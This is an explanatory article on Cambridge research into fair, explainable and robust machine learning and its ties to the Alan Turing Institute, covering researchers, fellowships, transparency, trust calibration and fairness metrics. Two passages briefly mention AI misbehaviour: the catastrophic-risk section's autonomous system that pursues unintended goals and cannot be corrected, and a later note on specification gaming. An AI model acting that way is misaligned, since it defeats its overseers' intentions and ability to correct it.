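# Trustworthy machine learning research at Cambridge and its links with the Alan Turing Institute

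## Who does this research and where

Trustworthy machine learning research studies the properties that would justify relying on a system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most of the work concerns fairness, explainability and robustness. At the University of Cambridge, a group around the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller has studied all three since about 2016. Many of its members have also held posts at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). The group typically studies decisions about individual people, such as whether to release a defendant on bail or how to treat a patient.

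Researchers in a separate field study how to keep far more capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. That field and trustworthy machine learning share some vocabulary and, at Cambridge, a few people, but it is harder to tell how much else they share.

### Models, classifiers and training data

In machine learning, a programmer chooses a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of spelling out every step as they would for a tax calculator. An algorithm then tunes the parameters until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. The tuned function is called the learned model, or just the model. A classifier is a model that outputs one of a fixed list of categories, such as "will return to court" and "will not return". Many classifiers first compute a score, and somebody has to pick the threshold at which the score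 counts as a yes.

In symbols, the training data are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ describes a case and $y_i$, the label, is the recorded answer. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\ell$ is a loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from the label.

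Much of the trouble comes from what this formula leaves out. It contains only an average, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on a small group. It doesn't reward a model for reaching answers in a way a person could follow, or for behaving sensibly on cases unlike the examples. It also treats every label as correct, including those that record somebody's prejudice, which matters most when the examples are human decisions. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, cites bail, job interviews and loans as cases where a model trained on past decisions can carry their biases forward and even make them worse.

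Machine learning systems were in use well before the recent wave of chatbots. *In tech we trust*, a University of Cambridge article about Weller and others, gives examples from medicine, where machine learning helps doctors diagnose cancer and diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), and from US courts, where algorithms inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

### Catastrophic-risk alignment

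Catastrophic-risk alignment is research on making very capable AI systems act as humans intend, so that they do not cause large-scale or irreversible harm, including, at the extreme, human extinction. A classifier that wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous seriously harms that defendant, but a court can in principle notice and reverse the error. Alignment researchers worry more about a system that can plan and act by itself, pursues something its developers did not intend, and cannot then be corrected.

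When the Turing Institute appointed David Krueger a fellow, he was an assistant professor in Weller's department, Engineering, and his work focused on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Turing Fellows announced*. In his statement there, Krueger pointed to "the lack of reliable methods for understanding and controlling AI systems" and argued that the world should urgently prepare to forgo some future AI technologies for a long time.

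Krueger's research topics included interpretability and robustness, which are also two of Weller's. That is only weak evidence that their work has much in common, because "robustness" can mean keeping a diagnosis steady when a scan is slightly noisy or keeping an autonomous agent within its instructions in a situation it has never met. Whether progress on one helps with the other depends on the details of the methods.

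### The Cambridge researchers

Adrian Weller worked in trading at investment banks and hedge funds for many years before moving into academic research. He is now Director of Research in Machine Learning in the Department of Engineering (University of Cambridge, *Adrian Weller*). Most of his work on fairness, explanation and robustness is based in the department's Machine Learning Group.

Weller lists several other affiliations on his own page, *Adrian Weller*, dated July 2026. He is a Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge centre that studies the consequences of AI for society, and runs its programme on trust and society. At the Turing Institute he is head of Safe and Ethical AI. He advises Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, and has co-organised workshops on reliable and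 safe machine learning since 2016. He has also held government advisory posts. Another Cambridge centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), lists him as a team member on its own page, also titled *Adrian Weller*.

According to the University of Cambridge, his CFI project in its early years covered how to make machine-learning decisions interpretable, how to make AI systems perform well in real-world settings, and whether empathy is possible, or desirable, in AI.

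Weller lists eight current PhD students and eight former group members. Two of the former members, Umang Bhatt and Miri Zilka, are now on the Cambridge faculty. Others have gone to universities, Google DeepMind, the self-driving car company Waymo and the investment firm Citadel. Much of the group's output is general machine learning research with no special bearing on trust, so counting all its publications would overstate Cambridge's work on trustworthiness. The four papers he lists for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, deal with more efficient training of language models, the measurement of statistical dependence, models for causal inference, and a way of encoding positions in graphs.

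Zilka became Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning in Engineering in February 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Miri Zilka*. She studies the use of algorithms in criminal justice and social care. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Miri Zilka* gives three reasons for choosing these domains: predictions there have life-changing consequences, people cannot opt out, and protective laws such as the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation, do not apply.

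Bhatt wrote his doctorate under Weller, then worked at the Turing Institute as a senior research associate and at New York University. He is now an Assistant Professor at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, where he belongs to CHIA. He studies how people and AI systems make decisions together, asking when a person can trust a system's output and how to test that under realistic conditions. He singles out healthcare, education and national security as settings for this work. Part of his funding came through CFI's work on trust and transparency, with donations from Google DeepMind and the Leverhulme Trust.

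Three more researchers work in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. Neil Lawrence studies machine learning systems as organisations deploy them, with many models and data sources feeding one another. In his talk *FIT Machine Learning Systems* (FIT stands for fair, interpretable and transparent), he argued that researchers had worked hard on the fairness and interpretability of single models but less on how a model fits into the wider system. This criticism applies to much of his colleagues' work. Mateja Jamnik studies reasoning and explanation, including concept-based models, which first predict features that people can name and then use those features to make a decision. Hatice Gunes works on machines that recognise and respond to human emotion and social behaviour, and on the biases such machines can have.

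Mihaela van der Schaar holds the university's chair in machine learning, AI and medicine and directs the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine. She works on machine learning for clinical use. In June 2026 she also became Chief AI Scientist at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, while keeping her Cambridge posts (Francis Crick Institute, *Mihaela van der Schaar appointed Crick Chief AI Scientist*, 2026).

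Weller, Bhatt and Zilka have worked together closely, and Jamnik has written with Weller on concept-based models. Lawrence, Gunes and van der Schaar run separate research programmes.

### The Alan Turing Institute and its fellows

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) founded the Institute in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. Its headquarters are in the British Library. It initially covered only data science. In 2017 it added AI to its remit on a government recommendation, and eight more universities joined later, according to the Institute's account in The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. Cambridge now belongs to the Turing University Network, which the Institute opened in 2023 to any UK university with an interest in the field, so its formal position is less distinctive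 than it was. The Institute has also had a very difficult few years, though a midterm review in November 2026 found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

Two titles connected with the Institute sound almost the same, and people often confuse them.

The Institute appoints university researchers as Turing Fellows. Under the current model, it runs an open call, which it plans to repeat each year, and picks established researchers whose interests fit its strategy. Fellows keep their university jobs, join the Institute's research community and help with public engagement. Matthew Juniper, a Cambridge engineer who became a fellow in the same round as Krueger, also went on secondment to the Institute under a separate arrangement.

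A Turing AI Fellowship is a government-funded grant for research at a university. The idea goes back to a 2017 review of the UK's AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti. The government put £46 million into the scheme and later added £20 million. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists thirty holders in three strands: five from a first round in 2019, fifteen mid-career researchers announced in November 2020, and ten "world-leading" researchers given awards between 2021 and 2024.

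The scheme's history helps explain the mix-up. The Institute ran the 2019 round, in which Lawrence won his award, and he has called it an Alan Turing Institute fellowship. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, led the later rounds through EPSRC, with the Institute as a partner.

C2D3, the Cambridge centre that looks after the university's relations with the Institute, lists three current Turing Fellows on its page *The Alan Turing Institute*: Juniper and the health data researchers Angela Wood and Michael Inouye. It separately lists four Cambridge winners of Turing AI Fellowships since 2019: Lawrence, Weller, Zoubin Ghahramani and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato. None of the three current Turing Fellows belongs to the trustworthy machine learning group, so the group's present ties to the Institute are chiefly through Weller's job there.

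Weller has held both titles. He was already a Turing Fellow at the time of *In tech we trust?*, before he won the grant. His post as head of Safe and Ethical AI is a leadership role inside the Institute and comes with neither title. A University of Cambridge profile of van der Schaar also describes her as a fellow of the Institute, although she is not among the three whom C2D3 now names.

### Weller's Turing AI Fellowship

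The government announced Weller's award on 27 November 2020, under the project title "Trustworthy Machine Learning". He was one of the fifteen mid-career fellows, and the plan in UKRI's *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world class AI research* was to develop new theory and practical algorithms around three "measures": fairness, interpretability and robustness. (The government's list of fellows has "explainability" in place of "interpretability". Researchers in this group often use the two words for much the same thing.)

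The project's areas of application were criminal justice and healthcare, chosen, according to UKRI, because both involve high-stakes decisions and have clear outcome goals. The claim about clear outcome goals is easier to accept for healthcare. A hospital can often find out whether a patient recovered, but police and court records show who was arrested or convicted, not who committed an offence.

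The plan also committed Weller to working with practitioners in each setting, on the grounds that the three properties interact and some trade-offs appear only in context. He said in the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows* that he hoped machine learning could make judicial decisions more consistent and efficient and improve outcomes for patients, but acknowledged that it raised important ethical concerns. In a recruitment notice for the group, Weller also expressed an interest in good performance from teams of people and machines, as well as from the AI system alone. Bhatt has since taken this line of research the furthest.

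UKRI's summary of the project lists two dangers, unfair biases and new vulnerabilities, and does not mention catastrophic risk. Both dangers are risks of systems that organisations were already using or about to use.

Public funding figures are available only for the fifteen fellows as a group. They shared £20 million from the government and £2.3 million from a programme for the mathematical sciences, or about £1.5 million each if divided evenly. Partner organisations promised more than £10 million in cash and in kind across all the projects. Each award was for five years. Weller's would have ended in November 2025 if counted from the announcement, but he still listed the fellowship as current in July 2026. A later start or an extension would explain the difference.

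This scheme also funded research on the subject outside Cambridge. Ivan Tyukin, then at Leicester, won an award in the same round for work on robust and certifiable AI, and Philip Torr at Oxford received one in 2021 for "Robust, Efficient and Trustworthy Learning".

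## What makes a machine learning system worthy of trust

Trust is an attitude. A patient who trusts a diagnosis acts on it without checking it. Trustworthiness is the property of a person or system that would justify that trust. A company that wants people to trust its software can therefore improve the software or try to persuade people to trust it as it is.

The Cambridge group draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Weller (2018), in his *Elson Ethics Lecture*, followed her in asking for "reliable measures of justified trustworthiness", because people who trust something make themselves vulnerable to it. O'Neill named competence, honesty and reliability as the qualities to require of a person. Competence and reliability carry over to machines fairly easily, but honesty doesn't, because a classifier has no intention to mislead anyone, even if the firm selling it might. Weller argued that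 a tool is never ultimately responsible for anything, so whoever deploys it must answer for its failures. For the systems themselves, he instead proposed reliable performance, fairness, privacy, transparency and "appropriate influence". The last reflects his concern that recommendation systems steer people towards what they will click on, at the expense of their long-term interests.

One of Weller's examples in the lecture shows how people could come to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Researchers trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves. Nearly all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and the huskies mostly did not, so the classifier learned to detect snow. It would have passed a test on photographs from the same collection, because they would have had the same pattern. Its developers might then have used it on an Arctic expedition, where it would have labelled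 every husky a wolf.

People can also trust an algorithm too little. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it. Many chose a human forecaster instead, even in a task where the humans made nearly twice as much error. According to *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, people lose trust in a person more slowly than in an algorithm that makes the same errors.

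Weller lists transparency among the things that make a system trustworthy. In the lecture slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Bhatt treats it as a way to demonstrate trustworthiness, and defines it as giving the people concerned relevant information about how a system works. Bhatt's version fits the husky case better, because a good explanation would have warned people not to rely on that classifier but would not have made it more reliable.

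### Eight purposes of transparency

People ask for transparency for different reasons, and information that satisfies one request can be useless for another. Weller (2017) distinguished eight types of transparency in *Challenges for Transparency*, a workshop paper that he extended in 2019. He separated the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who owns and releases it, and from the user.

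1. A developer wants to know how the system works, in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user wants a general sense of what the system does, in order to predict its behaviour in unforeseen circumstances.
3. Society at large wants to become comfortable with the system's strengths and limitations.
4. A user wants to know why the system reached one particular decision, such as a refusal of credit, in order to check and challenge it.
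5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants to audit a decision in detail, for instance after a self-driving car has crashed.
6. Testers want to monitor the system against safety standards.
7. A deployer wants users to feel comfortable with a decision so that they keep using the system.
8. A deployer wants to lead users into some action, such as buying a recommended product.

A complete record of a car's last few seconds before a crash would help the Type 5 investigator, but it wouldn't help a passenger decide whether to get in. Types 2 and 3 need a global explanation, which covers the whole system, while Types 4, 5, 7 and 8 need a local explanation, which covers a single decision.

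Weller argued that the first six types broadly benefit society, provided the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey a true understanding and hide no important details, much as a court asks a witness for the whole truth. He admitted that this is hard to define precisely. It is also hard to tell whether a person has understood an explanation. One test he discussed is to ask people what the system would output for a given input. Another is to have them explain the system to a newcomer and then test the newcomer. A third is to measure how much better someone performs a task after hearing the explanation, as when "try to control the center" improves a beginner's chess.

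Such tests matter because people can't always follow a simple model. Weller showed his lecture audience a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an action, and asked them to do whatever it prescribed for a sunny conference in Australia in 2017. The right answer was to stomp, but some of them applauded.

### Who benefits from an explanation

The last two types of explanation are given to the user but benefit the deployer. Weller's example was an online bookshop that tells a customer it is recommending one book because they bought another. The real calculation is probably much more complicated, and the shop gives the explanation to sell the book. Faithfulness is only a partial safeguard, since a deployer may be able to pick the most persuasive of many faithful explanations.

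The types can overlap. A bank's letter about a refused loan can help the applicant challenge the decision (type 4) and also make the applicant less inclined to try (type 7). The two types differ partly in the bank's motive, which the applicant can't see.

Weller used a psychology experiment to show that an explanation can soothe people without informing them. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people at a university library photocopier in New York. As each person was about to pay, an experimenter asked to use the machine first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). Weller reported that 60% agreed with no reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one.

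Those figures cover only small favours, in which the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. Langer and colleagues also tested large favours, in which the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed (group size) | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (15) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) |
| Large favour | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) |

For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference. Langer and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people comply out of habit with anything that has the form of a reason, but start to pay attention to its content once complying takes some effort. Weller also describes the researchers pushing into a queue, whereas Langer and colleagues left people out of the study if there was a line at the machine when the experimenter arrived.

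Even the small-favour result is uncertain. The 60% and 93% compliance rates represent nine and fourteen people in groups of fifteen. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data and called the study "just too noisy to be useful". He put the standard error of the 33-point difference at 14 points. With small and large favours pooled, compliance was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with a real one, so the empty reason added 12.5 points with a standard error of 11.

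A partial replication by Folkes (1984), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also went against it. It repeated the photocopier approach with different wordings and found that people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

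Being refused bail or credit is more like being asked the large favour than the small one, because the person affected has good reason to pay attention. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that an empty explanation would pacify a defendant, though the result might apply to book recommendations. Weller's broader warning about manipulation holds without the experiment, as long as the deployer has something to gain and the audience cannot check what it is told.

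### Transparency as a means

Weller also argued that transparency is sometimes a means to an end. In the lecture he asked his audience to choose between self-driving cars that people understand but that kill 100,000 people a year, and cars that nobody fully understands but that kill 1,000. He suggested that if safety is the aim, it may be better to spend money directly on safety than on interpretability. Society might end up relying on safety tests, as it does for aircraft autopilots.

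This argument is persuasive up to a point, but its example assumes that somebody already knows the death tolls. Nobody knows them before a car has driven very far, and the husky classifier shows that a system can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Examining how the system works inside is one way to find that out early. Transparency is still a means to an end in that case, but tests can't fully replace it. Tests also do little for a defendant who wants to contest a particular decision, because a good average record doesn't show that the system got that case right.

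The photocopier study has little bearing on whether transparency is a means or an end, because an empty reason gives no information and so isn't transparency. Weller's other main example, which he took from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly, is relevant to that question. It is a case of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network slows everyone down. Kelly explains in *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks* that each driver picks a route based on the delays they expect, and those delays depend on the routes other drivers pick.

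Six cars travel from $s$ to $t$, through either $u$ or $v$. If $x$ cars use a road, each of them incurs this delay:

- $10x$ on the roads $s \to u$ and $v \to t$
- $x + 50$ on the roads $u \to t$ and $s \to v$
- $x + 10$ on a road $u \to v$, which at first nobody knows about

Without the hidden road, three cars go each way. Every driver's delay is

$$10 \cdot 3 + (3 + 50) = 83$$

and nobody can do better by switching. Now everyone learns about the road from $u$ to $v$. One driver on the upper route tries it, going from $s$ to $u$ to $v$ to $t$. That driver's delay is $30 + 11 + 40 = 81$, a saving of 2. But there are now four cars on $v \to t$, so the three drivers on the lower route each face $53 + 40 = 93$. One of them switches to the new route as well, which takes $40 + 12 + 40 = 92$. At this point two cars are on each of the three routes, and every driver's delay is 92:

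$$10 \cdot 4 + (2 + 50) = 40 + (2 + 10) + 40 = 92$$

Any driver who switches again will do worse, so the traffic stays like this. Giving every driver the same true information has made each trip 9 units of time longer.

In a second version, all the drivers know about the road, but there is a one-half chance that it has roadworks, which would add 30 to the delay. If the drivers don't know whether there are roadworks, they expect an average extra delay of 15, which is enough to keep them off the road, and everyone's journey takes 83. If they do know, they avoid the road when there are roadworks (83) and use it when there are none (92), so the average journey takes 87.5. This version is closer to what people usually mean by transparency, because the drivers learn about the state of the system rather than gaining a new route.

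The arithmetic is right, and it shows that more accurate information doesn't always help, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. With two cars on the same network instead of six, revealing the road cuts everyone's delay from 61 to 52. The harm comes from drivers ignoring the delay they cause to others, and a suitable toll on the new road would fix that without hiding anything. Hiding the road would also work, but drivers would have to trust whoever hid it. Weller drew a modest lesson, telling his audience that rules requiring disclosure, such as the European Union's MiFID II for financial markets, can sometimes leave everyone worse off.

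### How transparency changes trust

If trust and trustworthiness can diverge, the sensible aim is for people to trust a system about as much as it deserves. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, reviewed the research on how to achieve this. They described a spectrum from "loafing", where people accept everything the machine produces, to "opposition", where they reject it all. They placed the ideal, "algorithmic vigilance", in the middle.

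Bhatt places people on this spectrum by how often their final decisions match the system's output, from always (loafing) to never (opposition). But agreement alone doesn't show whether someone is vigilant. If a system is right 95% of the time, a doctor who follows it in 95% of cases may be catching all its errors, or may be overruling it only when it is right.

In their review, Zerilli and colleagues mainly concluded that explanations are only one form of transparency and may not be the most useful. They thought it might help more to tell users how well the system has performed and how confident it is in a given output, or to shift tasks between person and machine as conditions change. They warned that too much information can overload people and lead them to follow a model even when it is wrong, and that a confusing explanation can put them off a good model. They also reported that people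 will keep using an algorithm that makes occasional mistakes if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A deployer could exploit this by offering token control just to keep people comfortable.

Later evidence doesn't fully support the preference for confidence information. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that greater transparency made people use an automated aid more accurately and trust it more, but information about the aid's confidence did neither. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* summarises an experiment with a simulated swarm of drones, in which trust based on the system's reliability made people rely on it more, whereas trust based on transparency made them better at rejecting its mistakes. The second effect is more valuable if the goal is to keep people vigilant.

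Transparency can lower trust as well as raise it. *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust* reports that transparency made employees think an AI system was more effective, which raised their trust, but also made them more uncomfortable, which lowered it.

Zerilli and colleagues also expected that reducing people's aversion to algorithms would matter more in the longer term than reducing their excessive enthusiasm. This looks doubtful now. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who were sceptical of AI caught its errors more reliably than people who liked it, and a bonus payment for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value themselves, which suggests that some loafing is a way to avoid effort. Weller and Bhatt have since worked with Inuwa-Dutse and Toniolo on *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation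 strategies in Human-AI teams*, which examines how people come to follow a machine's recommendations without thinking, and how to prevent it.

### Making the owners state their aims

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, a short article in *Science*, argued that explaining a system also reveals something about the organisation that uses it. Diane Coyle is a professor of public policy at Cambridge. They reasoned that because a person has to choose the quantity that training minimises or maximises, a public body that must explain its system has to be explicit about what it wants, including how much of one good it would give up for another. They concluded that these trade-offs may need public debate. They added that technical explanations will often work only if the organisation deploying the system is trustworthy and accountable.

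Coyle explained the difficulty more fully in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings. Many policies are compromises between people who want different things, and they last because nobody has to say which aim comes first. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set up an emergency loan scheme for businesses without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back, but if an algorithm is to hand out the loans, the government has to decide. The problem is smaller where interests coincide, as when a doctor and a patient both want an accurate diagnosis.

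Coyle's main example was the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It gave most weight to the grades each school had received in previous years, so strong pupils at schools with weak records lost out. It left out small classes, which spared many private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. If it had, Coyle suggested, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. After several days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used teachers' predictions.

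The case supports Coyle and Weller on the importance of stating aims, but it also shows a gap in their argument. Officials had to make their objective precise enough for a computer, yet the public learned what it was only after the damage was done. Automation forces an organisation to specify its aims internally, but it takes a law, a regulator or a scandal to make the organisation publish them.

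Even a complete and honest statement of a system's objective may not tell people how the system will behave. *Limits of value transparency in machine learning* points to specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way nobody intended. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, questions the common assumption that a mathematical trade-off, such as one between accuracy and fairness, corresponds directly to a conflict between social values. Such a trade-off can arise from the data or the options designers gave the model, and in that case the remedy may be to change those before debating how much weight to give each value.

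### Whether trustworthiness can be tested

The word "trustworthy" may be too loose to test. Durán and Pozzi observe that many technical solutions aim to make AI trustworthy, and ask what would make it so. The Cambridge group's own lists of what trustworthiness involves are inconsistent. The three measures in the plan for Weller's fellowship left out privacy and appropriate influence, which his lecture two years earlier had included. It is also unclear whether the word suits machines at all. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues examine this question in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, in connection with the EU's AI Act, which uses the language of trust between people to regulate technology. On a strict view, a machine can only be reliable, and trustworthiness belongs to whoever is answerable for it. Weller comes close to accepting this view when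 he says that tools are never ultimately responsible.

The best way to assess whether a system is trustworthy is to test the properties that the word covers separately, for a particular use. When Weller discussed how to define the faithfulness of explanations, he recommended working on one context at a time. Researchers can then measure faithfulness, at least roughly, by replacing the features that an explanation marks as important with neutral values and checking whether the model's output changes as much as it should. They can test fairness by comparing error rates between groups of defendants, and robustness by adding noise to a medical scan and checking whether the diagnosis stays the same.

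This answers most of the objection, but "appropriate influence" still has no agreed test. Good results in one setting are weak evidence of good results in another. The husky classifier, for example, would have failed in the Arctic. Someone also has to decide which properties matter for bail decisions and what standard a system must meet. Measurement cannot settle that, and Coyle and Weller would leave it to public debate.

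## Fairness

Anyone testing a system for fairness must first choose a definition, and the popular definitions conflict. Most concern a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision should not unfairly depend. From 2017 on, Weller and his co-authors criticised the standard definitions, proposed others, and looked for ways to check whether systems met them without anyone seeing the sensitive data. Little of this was purely Cambridge work. Krishna Gummadi, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, co-wrote four of the main papers. Counterfactual fairness, probably the most influential idea in this area, came from researchers at the Turing Institute, with no Cambridge author among them.

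### Parity of treatment and of impact

A bank discriminates directly if it sets a stricter standard for women than for men. It discriminates indirectly if it holds everybody to the same standard, women fail that standard more often, and the bank has no good justification for it.

Treatment parity rules out direct discrimination. The system must not use the sensitive attribute $z$ when it decides, so the decision $\hat{y} = f(x)$ depends only on a person's other features $x$. Impact parity is aimed at indirect discrimination, and requires favourable decisions to be equally common in every group. If $B_z(f)$ is the share of group $z$ that the classifier $f$ accepts, then

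$$B_z(f) = P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_z(f) = B_{z'}(f) \ \text{ for all groups } z, z'.$$

Many researchers use the term demographic parity to mean that an equal share of each group receives the favourable decision. A common variant, equality of opportunity, applies this requirement only to the people who deserve that decision, such as defendants who would not reoffend.

Such rules can conflict. Suppose that 50 out of 100 defendants in one group would comply with bail, and 20 out of 100 in another. A perfect predictor would release 50 and 20, which breaks impact parity even though every decision is correct. A more realistic predictor might release 80% of those who would comply and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. It would then release 50 people from the first group (40 who comply and 10 who don't) and 32 from the second (16 and 16). The error rates are equal,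 but a decision to release is right 80% of the time in the first group and only 50% in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova and, independently, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that when the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect predictor can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions.

### Preference instead of parity

A system can also achieve parity by refusing more people in the favoured group without accepting anyone new from the other, which leaves one group worse off and nobody better off. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) therefore asked which set of decisions each group would choose for itself, assuming that a group prefers the set that gives it the larger share of favourable outcomes.

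Their first definition, preferred impact, compares a classifier $f$ with some other classifier $f'$ that satisfies impact parity. Every group must do at least as well under $f$:

$$B_z(f) \ge B_z(f') \quad \text{for every group } z.$$

A parity rule might accept 40 loan applicants from each of two groups of 100, while another rule accepts 50 from one group and 45 from the other. The second rule breaks parity by five percentage points, but both groups prefer it because more of their applicants are accepted. Zafar and colleagues based this preference test on bargaining theory, in which two parties who can't agree on how to share a gain fall back on a default, which here is the parity rule.

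This definition covers only the preferences of groups. In principle, the second rule could reject all 40 people in the first group whom the parity rule would have accepted, and accept 50 of the other 60. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may disagree with their group, and leave individual preferences for later work.

The definition also adds nothing to parity when the number of favourable decisions is fixed. If the bank has money for exactly 80 loans, any rule that gives neither group fewer than 40 must give each group exactly 40, which is parity. The definition can help with bail, where a court may release as many people as it sees fit, but not with university places or jobs. And it depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is to reject everybody, which satisfies parity, then every other rule is preferable.

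The second definition, preferred treatment, applies when a system uses a separate classifier $f_z$ for each group. No group should be able to gain by presenting itself as another:

$$B_z(f_z) \ge B_z(f_{z'}) \quad \text{for all groups } z, z'.$$

Separate classifiers for each group can be far more accurate when the features that predict repayment differ between groups, but treatment parity forbids them, as does the law in many settings. Preferred treatment would permit them as long as no group would prefer another group's classifier. This is a weak safeguard by itself, because any system that uses a single classifier satisfies it automatically, including one in the paper's illustrations that rejects every man.

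Zafar and colleagues tested both definitions on artificial data designed so that accuracy and parity conflicted strongly. Without any constraint, the classifiers were 87% accurate but accepted 16% of one group and 85% of the other. Parity reduced accuracy to 57%, when guessing would have given 50%. Preferred impact was 76% accurate and gave both groups more favourable decisions than parity did, although the other group's classifier would have accepted 96% of one group instead of 86%. Preferred treatment reduced accuracy very little, but it also changed the acceptance rates very little, to 20% and 84%.

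On three real datasets, covering reoffending, income and police stops in New York, each definition alone allowed higher accuracy than parity. Imposing both gave slightly lower accuracy than parity on the income data, perhaps because each separate classifier has fewer examples to learn from.

Not everyone accepts the link to economics. Zafar and colleagues describe preferred treatment as envy-freeness between groups, but *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) calls it "fundamentally different" from envy-freeness and notes that their results are purely empirical. Zafar and colleagues also say that parity is sometimes the proper goal. Parity seems the right goal where an unequal share is itself the harm, as with jury service, or where the recorded outcomes reflect past prejudice, so that predicting them more accurately partly means reproducing that prejudice.

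### How unfair is an unfair system?

All these definitions give a yes or a no. In practice an organisation usually has to choose between systems that all fail, and wants to know which fails least. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a tool that economists use to measure how unequally a country shares out income. They replaced income with the benefit $b_i$ that person $i$ gets from the system:

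$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1$$

Here $y_i$ is the decision the person deserved (1 for favourable, 0 for unfavourable) and $\hat{y}_i$ is the decision they got. A correct decision is worth 1, an undeserved favour 2, and an undeserved refusal 0. The index with exponent 2, for $n$ people with mean benefit $\mu$, is

$$\mathcal{E}^2 = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

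The inequality measure is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and it falls whenever some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the worse-off person doesn't end up ahead.

| Person | Group | Deserved | Received | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | A | no | no | 1 |
| 3 | B | no | yes | 2 |
| 4 | B | yes | no | 0 |

The mean benefit is 1, so the index is $\frac{1}{8}(0 + 0 + 3 - 1) = 0.25$.

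Economists like this family of indices because they split exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. With $n_g$ people and mean benefit $\mu_g$ in group $g$,

$$\mathcal{E}^2 = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 \mathcal{E}^2_g}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right]}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

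Both groups in the example have a mean benefit of 1, so the between-group part is zero. Group A has no internal inequality. Group B has an index of 0.5 and contains half the people, so it accounts for all of the overall index of 0.25. Impact parity also holds because the system accepted one person from each group. A regulator who looked only at group averages would miss the inequality within Group B.

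But the split depends on how one scores the benefits, so one has to decide what counts as a benefit before using the split to locate unfairness. Everyone in group A got the right decision and nobody in group B did, which most people would call a difference between groups. Speicher and colleagues also allow a simpler score, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, which corresponds to equal accuracy. With that score the benefits are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the index doubles to 0.5, and all of it lies between the groups.

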